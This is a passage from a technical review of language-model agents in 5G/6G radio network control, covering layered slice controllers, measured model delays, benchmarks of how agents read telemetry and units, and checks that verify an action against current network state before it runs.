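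The researchers tested the upper two layers on a live 5G test network with four slices. Two carried heavy data traffic, one carried delay-sensitive traffic, and the operator upgraded the fourth from ordinary to premium service during the test. Every second, a small model read the last 5 s of measurements and capped each slice's share of the resource blocks. A larger model read one-minute summaries and could set only the policy that constrained those caps. The policy contained the goal, a minimum cap for each slice, and the largest change allowed in one step.

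The small model on its own, with fixed objectives, gave the premium slice 10.5 Mbit/s, but delays grew in the delay-sensitive slice. When the LLM supervised the small model, the premium slice got about 6% more throughput, and the delay-sensitive slice had an average delay of 22 ms. The combination also did better than an equal split and a rule-based controller.

The 6% gain is modest, and the comparison favours the layered version because the small model's fixed objectives took no account of the promotion. A person editing the same policy might have achieved as much. The test is decent evidence for changing goals and limits while a faster controller keeps running, but weaker evidence that an LLM has to make those changes.

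Navidan and colleagues tested the signal-processing layer only on recordings, because no complete open platform for real-time control was available. The tests therefore can't show whether the signal model would meet its deadlines in a working base station, which they list among the unsolved problems. New kinds of signal cut the signal model's accuracy at recognising radio technologies from 91% to 7%. Retraining brought it to 59% after 17 s and back to 91% after about 340 s. An LLM is fast enough to order retraining on this timescale.

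### Symbiotic agents

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic agents*, give the language model an even smaller job. Their system, built at the French research institute EURECOM, uses a simple formula to keep a slice at its target data rate:

new share = current share + K × (target rate − current rate)

The gain K determines how strongly the controller reacts. If K is too small, the slice takes many steps to reach its target, and if K is too large, the controller overshoots. The formula runs in about a microsecond, and on the test network the data rate responds within 5 ms.

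The language model only adjusts the gain, K. After every three to five targets, software calculates the average number of corrections per target. If the average exceeds two, the software sends the model the last ten gains and their results. The old gain stays in use until the model returns a new one. In one illustrated run, the model raised K from 0.3 to 0.7, and then to 1.1 and 1.5 when the car's signal got worse.

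The main experiment replayed the signal quality recorded on 78 vehicle journeys. The target was 20 Mbit/s, and poor coverage cut the cell's total capacity from 120 to 30 Mbit/s. Error here is the root-mean-square difference from the target.

| Controller | Error (Mbit/s) | Average corrections | Model's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, well-tuned fixed gain | 4.5 | 2.0 | None |
| Formula, badly tuned fixed gain | 12.0 | 61.0 | None |
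| Llama with 3 billion parameters adjusts the gain | 4.4 | 1.5 | 82 ms |
| GPT-4o adjusts the gain | 4.5 | 1.6 | About 450 ms |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters adjusts the gain | 11.8 | 59.5 | 69 ms |
| Gemma with 2 billion parameters adjusts the gain | 21.7 | 45.6 | 98 ms |
| GPT-4o sets the share directly | 12.8 | 1.8 | About 450 ms |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters sets the share directly | 48.0 | 3.4 | 135 ms |

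The paper's main claim is that its agents reduce error fivefold compared with language models that work alone. The reduction ranges from just under threefold for GPT-4o to tenfold for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The well-tuned formula is a more demanding baseline, because it did as well as the best agents with one fixed gain and no language model. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to find that gain by hand.

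Two of the small models tuned badly. The smallest Llama barely improved on the poor fixed gain, and Gemma did considerably worse than the fixed gain. Picking the fastest model in the table would save 13 ms but lose nearly all the benefit.

The 82 ms figure is the time the model takes to return a new gain, while the formula makes the adjustments. In the car example, 82 ms is about 19 coherence times, so even this model would be too slow to follow the fine state of the channel.

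A second type of symbiotic agent negotiates data rates between companies that share a network. Before the language models bargain, an optimiser calculates a range that should contain the best compromise. The models must bid inside the range or justify a bid outside it. Adding the range cut GPT-4o's average error from 9.0 to 0.6 Mbit/s, but the optimiser alone had an error of only 0.9 Mbit/s and finished almost instantly. The negotiations took 10 to 48 s, which is fast enough for agreeing a contract but far too slow for scheduling.

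In a demonstration with both types of agent, the system used 44% fewer resource blocks than it did with a fixed target of 55 Mbit/s. Part of this saving came from providing less service. When coverage became poor, the negotiating agents lowered the target to 13 Mbit/s, and later they agreed to switch the radio network off for about 100 s.

### MX-AI and its 50 queries

Researchers at EURECOM and partner organisations also built MX-AI, which lets an operator question and control a 5G test network in ordinary language (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025). They tested it on 50 queries. Forty were questions about the network's state, such as how many phones were connected, and only ten were requests for changes, such as deleting a terminal or setting a slice to 10 Mbit/s.

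With GPT-4.1, the system carried out all ten changes correctly, and its answers scored an average of 4.1 out of 5. It took 8.8 s from prompt to finished action. Each query needed eight steps of about 1.1 s, so timing a single model call would greatly underestimate the agent's delay.

An agent that fails on a quarter of such requests would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The measure also covers only whether the change matched the request. The operator had already chosen the action, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would choose one itself. *Agentic AI for 6G radio access network automation*, Chatzistefandinis's doctoral thesis from June 2026, reports the same scores and delay but gives the number of queries as 150.

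The smaller models were faster but showed less understanding of the network. A 3-billion-parameter Llama took 1.3 s and also made all ten changes correctly, but its answers about the network scored only 1.9. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model made none of the changes correctly. The small Llama's action score alone could lead a buyer to conclude that it was ready to make decisions, when it had only followed clear instructions.

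### The newest measured delays

*CoSlice* (November 2026) reported that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, running on a powerful workstation graphics card, took 508 ms to coordinate several slice controllers. The controllers, which are small neural networks, took 6.5 ms. Adding the language model reduced the average violation of the slices' service targets by 7.6% with three slices but only 1.0% with six. The worst cases improved more, by 7 to 17%.

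*Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (October 2026) tested models on ordinary processors without a graphics card. The most accurate model took 312 ms to classify one data record, and none answered within 100 ms. Size did not reliably predict speed, as one model with 2.7 billion parameters took 3.1 s and another with 3.8 billion took 0.9 s.

The symbiotic agents' 82 ms therefore remains near the fast end of the published results, but it depends on a short prompt and a very narrow task. GPT-4o's delay rose from about 0.47 s with a memory of ten past actions to 1.1 s with 100.

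In the most informative study of where to put a model, *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent operators' intents through real O-RAN software to a base station. The median time to interpret an intent ranged from 0.286 to 2.35 s depending on the model, while sending the resulting policy and command took less than 25 ms. The fastest system was a decision model, which selects each field of a policy from a fixed list instead of writing text. It met the near-real-time controller's one-second limit on 99.8% of calls, compared with 17.9% and 0% for two hosted LLMs.

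Queues made the delays worse. When two intents arrived every second, two of the models could not keep up, and one request in twenty waited more than 34.5 s with one model and 20.3 s with the other. A model that seems fast enough when tested on single requests could therefore be too slow during a major incident, when many arrive at once.

A faster model won't help much if most of the delay comes from elsewhere. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) estimates that its control loop takes about 7 s, most of it to put the change into effect. *SlicePlanner* (2026) describes an agent that makes a decision every second using the last 10 s of data. If such an agent used the average over that window and traffic jumped from 10 to 20 Mbit/s, the average would be only 11 Mbit/s one second later.

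### What can still go wrong

Layering keeps slow models away from fast decisions, but the lower layers quickly carry out whatever goals and limits they receive, including wrong ones.

In an abbreviated example from Navidan and colleagues, an operator's intent is mistranslated into a policy. The operator asks for priority for slice 4 "under congestion" and says not to starve the others. The policy's stated goal omits the condition about congestion. The policy also turns "do not starve" into minimum caps of 10 and 15 for the two ordinary slices, numbers the operator never gave. Those numbers may be sensible, but a check of the policy's format would also have accepted 1 and 1.

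Such errors are fairly common. On the largest networks in their benchmark, Li and colleagues found that two hosted LLMs translated about 96 to 97% of intents correctly and the fast decision model translated 91%, though the difference could be due to chance. Assuming an operator issued 20 intents a day, the LLMs would produce roughly one wrong policy every day or two and the decision model roughly two a day, and each would stay in force until somebody noticed it.

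An LLM that sets an optimiser's objective can weight it badly. Suppose it tells the optimiser to maximise the premium slice's rate in Mbit/s minus w times another slice's delay in milliseconds. One setting gives 11 Mbit/s and 22 ms, and another gives 12 Mbit/s and 60 ms (assumed figures). With w at 0.05, the scores are 9.9 and 9.0, so the optimiser chooses the first setting. With w at 0.01, the scores are 10.8 and 11.4, so it chooses the second, which adds 1 Mbit/s but nearly triples the delay. Both weights look harmless in a policy file. A hard limit of 30 ms on the delay would exclude the second setting whatever the weight.

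**Limits that are too loose.** Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein let their model choose any positive gain. Assume that a slice's data rate is proportional to its share of the blocks. In poor coverage, with a total capacity of 30 Mbit/s, each percentage point of the blocks carries 0.3 Mbit/s. A gain of 3, which changes the share by 3 points per Mbit/s of error, works well there because each correction removes 90% of the error. When the car returns to good coverage, each point carries 1.2 Mbit/s, and the same gain makes each correction 360% of the error. An error of 1 Mbit/s becomes 2.6 Mbit/s in the opposite direction, then 6.8 Mbit/s in the original direction, and the swings grow until the share alternates between its minimum and maximum. The controller makes a correction every 5 ms, so this happens well before a model that takes 82 ms can respond. An upper limit of 1.6 on the gain would have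 prevented this, because each correction would be at most 192% of the error, and the swings grow only above 200%.

A limit on the size of each step can also give less protection than it appears to when steps are frequent. The example policy from Navidan and colleagues allows a change of up to 5 points per step, and the small model takes a step every second. A slice's cap could therefore fall from 25 to its minimum of 10 in 3 s, while the supervisor reads summaries only once a minute.

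A single agent can make a network oscillate by reacting to the effects of its own earlier action. In a hypothetical example, a slice has 20% of the blocks and always needs 30%. The agent corrects the whole gap once a minute, but each report it receives describes the minute before the latest change.

| Minute | Share in the report | Agent's change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +10 | 30% |
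| 1 | 20% | +10 | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | −10 | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | −10 | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 0 | 20% |

From minute 6 the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each decision looks reasonable given the report the agent had, so an engineer who reviewed them one by one might approve them all. The agent's first change was correct, and it should have waited for a report that reflected that change before making another. Correcting only half the gap each time would also have stopped the cycle, with the share peaking at 32.5% and settling at 30%.

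*Taming the Agentic RAN* uses two such safeguards: a minimum waiting time between changes, and a deadband, a range of small differences that the controller ignores. The waiting time has to be longer than the whole loop's delay, or the agent will act on reports that predate its last change.

*The LLM as a Network Operator* (Giwa, Adewole and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for a loop like this to settle. The paper combines the agent and the network into one function, F, which turns the network's present state into its next. If F always brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, applying F repeatedly leads to a single stable state. The paper doesn't prove that any real network meets this condition and calls this a major open problem. An LLM may also give different answers to the same input, in which case F is not a single function and the result does not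 directly apply. For now, operators have to establish stability by testing.

### Should language models move into faster loops?

In *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) argue for moving language models closer to the radio. Specialised models often fail in conditions that their training data didn't include, and they can't read a fault log or an operator's instruction. They can also work against each other. Gajjar and Shah propose putting small language models in the near-real-time controller, where they would rewrite the specialised models' objectives and limits as circumstances change, but wouldn't schedule individual resource blocks. They expect better chips and compressed models to reduce the delay that language models add.

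The gains from *CoSlice* give this some support, since a model that needs half a second improved the work of much faster controllers. Some decisions also can't wait for a one-minute review, for example when an emergency suddenly changes which users should have priority.

The strongest evidence against the faster arrangement comes from Li and colleagues, who tested it directly. In a simulated network of 21 cells, models that set each cell's priorities every second did not measurably reduce service violations compared with models that interpreted each intent once and left the rest to a numerical xApp. They made violations worse in 5 of 28 comparisons. The slower models also did not measurably harm users in the main test. The speed of the phones and the rate of new intents mattered more than the choice of model. One simulation can't settle the question, but it suggests that speeding up the language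 model often brings little benefit when a numerical controller already tracks radio conditions.

A model that decides more often also makes more mistakes. Assuming one decision in a thousand is wrong, a model that decides once a minute makes about 1.4 mistakes a day, and one that decides every second makes about 86. Faster models also tend to be smaller, and the results from MX-AI and the symbiotic agents show how unreliable some small models are. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) warns that with existing frameworks, a faulty dApp inside the base station can slow down or stall the whole cell.

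Language models can also contribute to a fast loop without running in it. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a model writes the code that divides resources before that code is used. Engineers can inspect the finished program, which then runs about once a second and always gives the same output for the same input. *Advanced AI Service Provisioning in O-RAN through LLM Engine Integration* (2026) similarly describes an LLM agent that commissions a small classifier, which answers in under 5 ms. The paper puts the delay of an 8-billion-parameter language model at 100 to 500 ms.

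A reasonable default is to let LLMs set only goals and limits. A supplier who wants to put one in a faster loop should first show that it beats a well-tuned numerical controller on the same network, counting the full delay and with many requests arriving at once. Several published comparisons use an untuned controller or a language model working alone as the baseline, and both are easy to beat.

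## Testing whether the agent reads measurements correctly

An agent can misread its data even when it has plenty of time to decide. The figure it needs is rarely available directly, so it usually has to fetch several readings, convert them, put them into a formula and compare the result with a goal. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong command that looks ordinary.

### From a reading to a promise

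In an example from *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), someone on a university campus wants to browse the web. The network has a 90 MHz slice for ordinary data, which 12 people are already using.

1. The agent recognises web browsing as ordinary data, which doesn't need very short delays, and picks that slice.
2. It calls a tool with the person's coordinates and gets back a CQI of 8.
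3. It divides the slice equally among 13 people: 90 / 13 = 6.92 MHz.
4. It looks up CQI 8 in a standard table, which gives 1.91 bits per second for each hertz.
5. It multiplies the two: 6.92 × 1.91 = 13.2 Mbit/s.

If the operator had promised this person 10 Mbit/s (an assumption added here), the agent would conclude that the network can keep the promise.

An agent that forgets to count the new user applies the wrong formula, dividing by 12 and getting 14.3 Mbit/s. If it skips the tool call, it has to invent a CQI. It might do every calculation correctly and then report the 6.92 as the data rate. An arithmetic slip could change 13.2 Mbit/s to 12.3 Mbit/s, and a unit slip could change it to 13.2 kbit/s. A reader can easily miss the thousandfold unit error because the digits are right.

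### A thousandfold error in the units

Powers invite this mistake because engineers use both dBm and a similar unit, dBW, which is relative to one watt instead of one milliwatt:

power in watts = 10^((dBm − 30) / 10) = 10^(dBW / 10)

So 30 dBm is 1 watt, and 30 dBW is 1,000 watts.

A command to transmit at 1,000 watts would probably do nothing, because a small base station can't produce that much power and its software should reject the value. But an agent that misreads a measurement may choose a harmful setting that the software accepts. Suppose a small cell transmits at 30 dBm, the signal loses 115 dB on its way to a phone, and interference and noise total −95 dBm. The phone receives −85 dBm, so its SINR is 10 dB. An agent that reads the 30 as dBW calculates a received signal of −55 dBm and an SINR of 40 dB. It concludes that the cell is wasting energy and lowers the power by 20 dB, which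 the radio accepts. The phone's real SINR drops to −10 dB. In the mapping that WirelessBench uses, the lowest CQI starts at −6.7 dB, so the phone probably loses its connection.

A plausibility limit would catch some of these errors, since no small cell transmits at 1,000 watts. It would miss errors that produce normal values. For example, if a counter reports a cell's load as the fraction 0.94 and the agent reads it as 0.94%, the agent mistakes a nearly full cell for a nearly empty one. The limit wouldn't flag this reading because many cells really are nearly empty at four in the morning.

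### A wrong CQI carried forward

Now suppose the web user's true CQI is 5 but the agent uses 8. Tong and colleagues note that a 5 m error in a predicted position can shift the CQI by two or three levels. A car at 15 m/s travels 5 m in a third of a second.

| Step | Agent's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| CQI | 8 | 5 |
| Bits per second per hertz | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Bandwidth | 6.92 MHz | 6.92 MHz |
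| Throughput | 13.2 Mbit/s | 6.1 Mbit/s |
| Promise of 10 Mbit/s | Kept | Broken |

The base station still uses the phone's true CQI, so the data arrive intact but at less than half the expected rate.

The bandwidth is right here because the slice is divided equally, whatever the CQI. An agent that allocates bandwidth according to need would also get the bandwidth wrong. It would calculate that 10 Mbit/s takes 10 / 1.91 = 5.2 MHz, but the user actually needs 11.4 MHz and would get only 4.6 Mbit/s. If the agent instead read a CQI of 8 as 5, it would reserve 11.4 MHz when 5.2 MHz is enough, and other users would lose the difference.

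The agent's figures all agree with one another, so rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake, and someone has to go back to the CQI. Language models seem to be poor at recovering from mistakes made earlier in a line of reasoning. In *TeleResilienceBench*, Gajjar, Ojo and Shah (2026) took 818 multiple-choice telecom questions that a small model had answered wrongly, cut off its reasoning halfway, and had eight other models continue from there. The best of them, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, reached the right answer 29.1% of the time. It repeated the original wrong answer in 25.7% of cases and gave a different wrong answer in 44.4%.

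All eight were small or medium-sized models, and one model had already answered the questions incorrectly, so some of these failures occurred because the questions were hard, not because the models inherited mistakes. Still, a second model checking the first should probably start from the raw readings, without the first model's notes.

### What WirelessBench measures

WirelessBench, published in March 2026, is the most detailed test of these errors. It has 3,392 items on three levels, and the scores below come from the three-quarters that the researchers set aside for testing.

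| Level | Items | Task | GPT-4o alone | Tool-using system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,392 | Solve a textbook problem, such as the capacity of a channel | 60.32% | 81.02% |
| 2 | 1,000 | Choose a slice for a request and find the CQI, bandwidth and throughput | 72.45% | 86.18% |
| 3 | 1,000 | Predict where a moving user will be, do the same for that place, and check a minimum rate | 71.22% | 86.72% |
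| Average of the levels | | | 68.00% | 84.64% |

On levels 2 and 3, the question leaves out the CQI, and the agent has to get it from a ray-tracing tool based on a simulation of how radio waves travel among the buildings of a Hong Kong campus. An agent that doesn't notice the CQI is missing can get the throughput right only by luck. The tool always returns the simulation's value, so the test doesn't cover stale, conflicting or deliberately falsified data, which need separate checks.

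A numerical answer gets full marks if it is within 1% of the reference, 0.9 if within 5%, 0.7 if within 10%, and zero otherwise. An answer with the wrong units or the wrong power of ten gets zero, however close its digits are. On levels 2 and 3, the score is a weighted sum over four or six fields.

This separates tolerable errors from the rest, but the score alone doesn't show how severe the rest are. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses the wrong formula and answers 150 kHz when the correct bandwidth is 180 kHz. It scores zero, the same as a model that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

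The researchers also sorted GPT-4o's errors by type: 31% were wrong formulas, 28% were errors in linking one step to the next (such as using a bandwidth as a throughput), 23% were unit or magnitude errors, and 18% were arithmetic errors. The scores include partial credit, so they don't show how many answers were wrong. If 30 in every 100 were, about seven of those would be unit or magnitude errors.

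Agents that used tools made almost none of these errors. The system that scored 84.64% could run Python code and had a program for converting units. This result suggests that converting units in ordinary software, which takes little computation, removes most of the worst errors.

The 16.64-point gap between the two systems is less informative than it looks. Tong and colleagues point out that GPT-4o on its own had no access to the ray-tracing tool, so it lacked information the tool-using system had. They also built the better system around the tasks and scoring of their own benchmark. They consider AFlow, an agent framework by other researchers that scored 73.29%, about five points above GPT-4o, a cleaner but partial comparison.

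Level 1 questions contain all the necessary readings, so the tools supply no hidden information there. Qwen-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4o, scored 58.34% on level 1 by itself and 81.02% as part of the tool-using system. When the researchers removed the tools in a separate trial, the system's score fell by 19 points. The tools therefore seem to help a good deal even when the question includes every reading, though the system's prompts also contained formulas chosen for these tasks.

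The level 2 score also shows how an average can hide a serious failure. Models without the tool earned less than 5% of the marks for CQI, but that field counts for only 15% of the total. Slice type and bandwidth count for 60%, so GPT-4o's total of 72.45% must include at least 11 points for throughput figures, even though it almost never had the right CQI.

The reference answers aren't perfect either. Language models helped write about three-quarters of the items. When three graduate students checked a sample of 150, they found six wrong answers, which the researchers corrected. If the rest of the benchmark has the same error rate, about 130 wrong answers remain, so small differences between high-scoring agents mean little.

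### Results from newer models

The version of GPT-4o in these tests dates from August 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat, using 600 WirelessBench items with faults added to the telemetry. With direct prompting, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.539 on the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.508. Both scores are lower than GPT-4o's, but they don't show that newer models read measurements worse, because the added faults changed the test.

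Lu and colleagues also tested their agent without a program that standardises names and units, for example by turning Gbit/s into Mbit/s. The agent took an unsafe action in 47 of 600 cases with the program and 94 without it. A later audit found that 39 of the 47 were scoring mistakes, so the program probably reduces unsafe actions by more than half. The remaining eight all occurred in cases with altered names or units, which suggests that such programs need testing too.

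In *EMRB*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models recordings of raw radio signals and let the models write Python to analyse them. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 78.9%, followed by Grok-4.5 at 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 70.3%. The 14 models averaged 84.9% on basic measurements, such as a signal's frequency or strength, but only 21.2% on designing a system from several measurements.

Part of that drop comes from the test itself. On the three easier levels, the prompt states how many signals there are and roughly where to find them, and on the hardest level a mistake in an early part also loses credit for later parts. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to keeping track of which value belongs to which signal as the analysis gets longer. In a mobile network, the equivalent mistake would be assigning a correct reading to the wrong cell. Adding a fixed program that surveyed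 the recording first and a self-check at the end raised three models' scores by 3.8 to 17.6 points.

Diagnosing faults is harder still. For Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CTBench*, agents investigated faults by sending commands to a program that replayed the recorded output of real network equipment. The researchers scored the diagnosis and the steps behind it separately:

| Model | Correct root cause | Experts' diagnostic steps carried out |
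|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 41.1% |

DeepSeek gathered more of the evidence than Claude did but found half as many causes. So an agent can be good at collecting readings but bad at interpreting them, or it can reach the right answer without the evidence an engineer would want before acting. The scores in the second column may be somewhat too low, because Yan and colleagues accept only one set of commands for each task. Each model also ran in one of three agent programs, which may explain some of the differences between models.

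### Why quizzes and exact answers mislead

An exact-match test accepts only the reference answer or one extremely close to it. If the correct rate is 13.2 Mbit/s, answers of 13.1 Mbit/s and 13.2 kbit/s both count as wrong. When Tong and colleagues rescored their results with a tolerance of 0.1%, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.00% to 51.82%, and the tool-using system's fell from 84.64% to 79.05%. GPT-4o therefore lost 16 points mostly to small inaccuracies that would make no difference to a network. An agent that rounds too early and one that regularly confuses dBm with dBW could both score 80% on such a test.

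Telecom knowledge quizzes mostly test whether a model remembers definitions and standards. The question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so the model doesn't have to notice that a reading is missing. *6G-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test, LDOT, in which models including GPT-4o and o3-mini did reasonably well on concepts but poorly on mathematics and optimisation, where the best reached 44%. Letting the models look things up helped with concepts but not much with optimisation. Gajjar and colleagues found that the difficulty labels in existing telecom tests mainly reflect how obscure a fact is, so even "hard" questions may not test reasoning.

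A quiz can still rule out a model that doesn't know what CQI means, but it doesn't test how the model will act on a CQI of 5 from the wrong cell.

### A test procedure

Operators can test an agent on their own records before giving it write access. Bilal and colleagues also recommend replaying past situations in an isolated environment, because an agent that does well on static questions may still be fragile.

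1. **Collect cases from the logs.** Include quiet nights, surges and past faults. Have an engineer write down the correct result of every step, and have a second engineer solve the case without seeing the answers. This takes real effort: Yan and colleagues discarded 125 of their 359 expert-written tasks and had to revise 154 of the 234 they kept.

2. **Replay the telemetry.** Connect the agent to a program that returns the recorded readings and logs any command without running it. Record more readings than the engineers used, because the agent may ask for others. Replay tests the agent's reading and its first decision. It can't show how the network would have responded, so repeated adjustments need a simulator.

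3. **Vary the units and formats.** Make copies of each case with the same physical facts in a different form. Change dBm to dBW or watts, Mbit/s to kbit/s and percentages to fractions, rename fields, and reorder columns. The decision should stay the same. In other copies, delete a unit label or a necessary reading. The agent should then ask for what is missing or decline to act, and a confident answer counts as an error even if it happens to be right.

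4. **Score each step.** Check the choice of tool, the coordinates or cell name the agent sent, the value and unit it took from the reply, the formula, the result and the final decision. Score later steps twice, once against the true values and once against the agent's own earlier values. In the web user's case, a throughput of 13.2 Mbit/s is wrong against the truth but correct for a CQI of 8, so the fault lies in the CQI and not in the multiplication.

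5. **Count catastrophic errors separately.** Define them before the test. Wrong units, errors of a factor of ten or more, readings assigned to the wrong cell, and any misreading that leads to a harmful command are a reasonable start. Report the number of cases in which they occurred next to the average score, and don't let good results elsewhere offset them.

6. **Repeat every case.** *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents outside telecoms, runs each task three times and has a measure that counts only tasks where all three runs succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, passes all three only 73% of the time. Repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the equipment's software, since an update can change a unit or a field name.

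The number of test cases limits how low an error rate the test can establish. If an agent makes catastrophic errors in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 cases without a catastrophic error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, or five errors a day for an agent that makes 500 changes a day. After 3,000 such cases, the limit is 0.1%, or one error every two days. Repeated runs and reformatted copies of the same case don't count towards n, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

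## Checking an action against the current state of the network before it runs

An agent can read every measurement correctly, calculate without error and still send a harmful command, because the network keeps changing while the agent works. An execution check guards against this by testing, just before an action runs, whether current data and rules still support it.

### A guarantee that fails after eight seconds

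Suppose an operator has guaranteed a broadcaster's van 50 Mbit/s. At noon the van's SINR is 20 dB, a ratio of 100, and the agent calculates what a 10 MHz channel can carry:

10 million × log2(1 + 100) = 67 Mbit/s

That is enough, so the agent drafts a command to reserve 10 MHz for the van. The command reaches the base station 8 s later, about as long as MX-AI took to carry out a request. By then a lorry has parked between the van and the antenna, and the SINR has fallen to 5 dB, a ratio of about 3.2:

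10 million × log2(1 + 3.2) = 21 Mbit/s

The guarantee fails, and other users have lost 10 MHz to it. Keeping the promise at 5 dB would take about 24 MHz.

The agent's calculation was correct for conditions at noon. A 10 MHz channel carries 50 Mbit/s as long as the SINR stays above about 15 dB, so the check should compare the current SINR with that threshold before the action runs.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) took approvals that were correct when issued and checked them against the recorded state of five simulated systems eight control steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become wrong, depending on the system. If a system takes a control step every 0.25 s, eight steps last 2 s.

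In one of the five systems, a network of connected devices, an action was acceptable only if packet loss was at most 10%, and 24.0% of approvals expired. A faster check would probably have helped little, because after a single step the correct verdict had already changed in nearly half of all cases, either from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse, and that share barely rose afterwards.

### Five tests for each reading

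WirelessOpsAgent, built by Lu and colleagues, keeps a record of each field that an action depends on. The record contains the field's value, unit and source, when it was measured and when it arrived, its age limit, and any earlier values it was derived from. A field is valid only if it passes five tests. The van's figures, with assumed times and limits, illustrate these tests.

1. **Schema.** The field must be the quantity that the calculation needs. A program can safely treat "channel quality index" as another name for CQI. A field labelled only "quality" could be several things, so it fails.
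2. **Unit.** The unit must be known and convertible. A program can turn 0.05 Gbit/s into 50 Mbit/s, but it can't do anything with a bare 0.05.
3. **Source.** The value must trace back to a reading in the record. If the model made up the 20 dB, there is no such reading.
4. **Age.** The time since the measurement must not exceed the field's limit. The van's SINR dates from 12:00:00 and has a limit of 2 s, so at 12:00:08 it fails.
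5. **Conflict.** Trusted sources must not disagree about the same quantity, and a reading that arrives late must not replace a newer one.

The age test uses the time of measurement because a reading can spend several seconds in a queue and still look new when it arrives.

In the system by Lu and colleagues, a value that the agent calculates inherits the age of its oldest input. Suppose the agent worked out the 67 Mbit/s at 12:00:07, from an SINR reading taken at 12:00:00 and a bandwidth reading taken at 12:00:06. At 12:00:08 the calculation is one second old, but the system treats the result as 8 s old because the SINR reading is.

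This rule can block too many actions if applied literally. A cell's total bandwidth might stay the same for a month, and a rate calculated from it and a fresh SINR would then count as a month old. It is safer to check each input against its own age limit and treat the result as expired once any input has expired.

Once the fields are valid, the check covers the plan as a whole. The total bandwidth given to users must not exceed what the cell has, and each user must get the promised minimum. A handover must meet its required margin and waiting time.

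The agent can repair some faults by renaming a field, converting a unit, or switching to a second source that is up to date. It then recalculates only the values that depend on the repaired field and runs the tests again. It also runs the same tests on its own memory, so it can't fill a gap with a figure it remembers from an hour ago.

### Apply, hold, retry, escalate or abstain

A failed check can call for quite different responses. Lu and colleagues distinguish five outcomes:

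| Outcome | When it is right | For the van |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | Every field and the whole plan pass | A new reading gives 18 dB, enough for 60 Mbit/s |
| Escalate to a person | Sources disagree, a field is ambiguous, or several unrelated faults occur together | Two trusted sources give 20 dB and 5 dB for the same moment |
| Retry | A source is temporarily unavailable and accepts another request | The telemetry server is overloaded and asks for a 2 s wait |
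| Hold | A necessary reading is too old and a new one should arrive | The SINR is 8 s old and the van reports again in a second |
| Abstain | None of the others fits | A new reading gives 5 dB, so the data are sound but the plan fails |

The agent checks the outcomes in this order and takes the first that applies. For example, if two sources conflict and a third is overloaded, it escalates, because another request to the overloaded source may not resolve the conflict. After abstaining, it needs a new plan, such as reserving 24 MHz or telling the broadcaster that the guarantee can't be met.

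Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not automatically safe. If the agent holds an action that would relieve an overloaded cell, users have poor service until the hold ends. Each hold therefore needs a time limit and a fallback, such as a conservative setting or a call to an engineer.

While the agent waits for a new reading, the others get older. Suppose a plan needs two readings that each expire after 1.5 s. Each arrives every 4 s, and the two arrive 2 s apart. Whenever one arrives, the other has already expired, so the agent never acts. Whoever sets the age limits has to know how often each source reports.

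### Running the check at the last moment

A check made too early can cause an outage by itself, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, with no language model involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several independent programs update the list of network addresses through which customers reach DynamoDB, a database service. Each program checks once, before it starts, that its plan for the list is newer than the one in force.

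One program passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another program applied a newer plan. The delayed program overwrote that plan with its old one, which a clean-up routine then deleted because of its age, leaving the list empty. The automatic system couldn't repair the list, so engineers had to. Customers could not connect to the database for nearly three hours, and failures in other services continued into the next afternoon.

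The check was correct when the program made it. Repeating it immediately before each change would have prevented the outage.

Language-model agents have the same weakness, since the model has to process each reading before it calls the next tool. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office tasks, such as managing a calendar. In 56 of them, the correct solution involved reading something and later acting on the assumption that it hadn't changed. Combining the two steps in a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.7 s to 0.07 s in tests with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

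For the van, the tool that reserves bandwidth could read the SINR itself and refuse to continue if it is below 15 dB. The model would supply the threshold with the command, and its delay would matter much less because the tool would check the SINR just before acting.

Network equipment can make a similar check on its settings. In *Transaction ID Mechanism for NETCONF*, a draft for a widely used configuration protocol, Lindblad (2025) proposes that equipment label each version of its configuration. An agent would send the label it last read along with its change, and the equipment would reject the change if anyone had altered that part of the configuration since. A related protocol, RESTCONF, already offers this check. The check would stop an agent from overwriting a change that an engineer made a moment earlier, but the draft leaves out measurements and statistics, so it wouldn't detect the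 fall in the van's SINR.

### Setting the age limits

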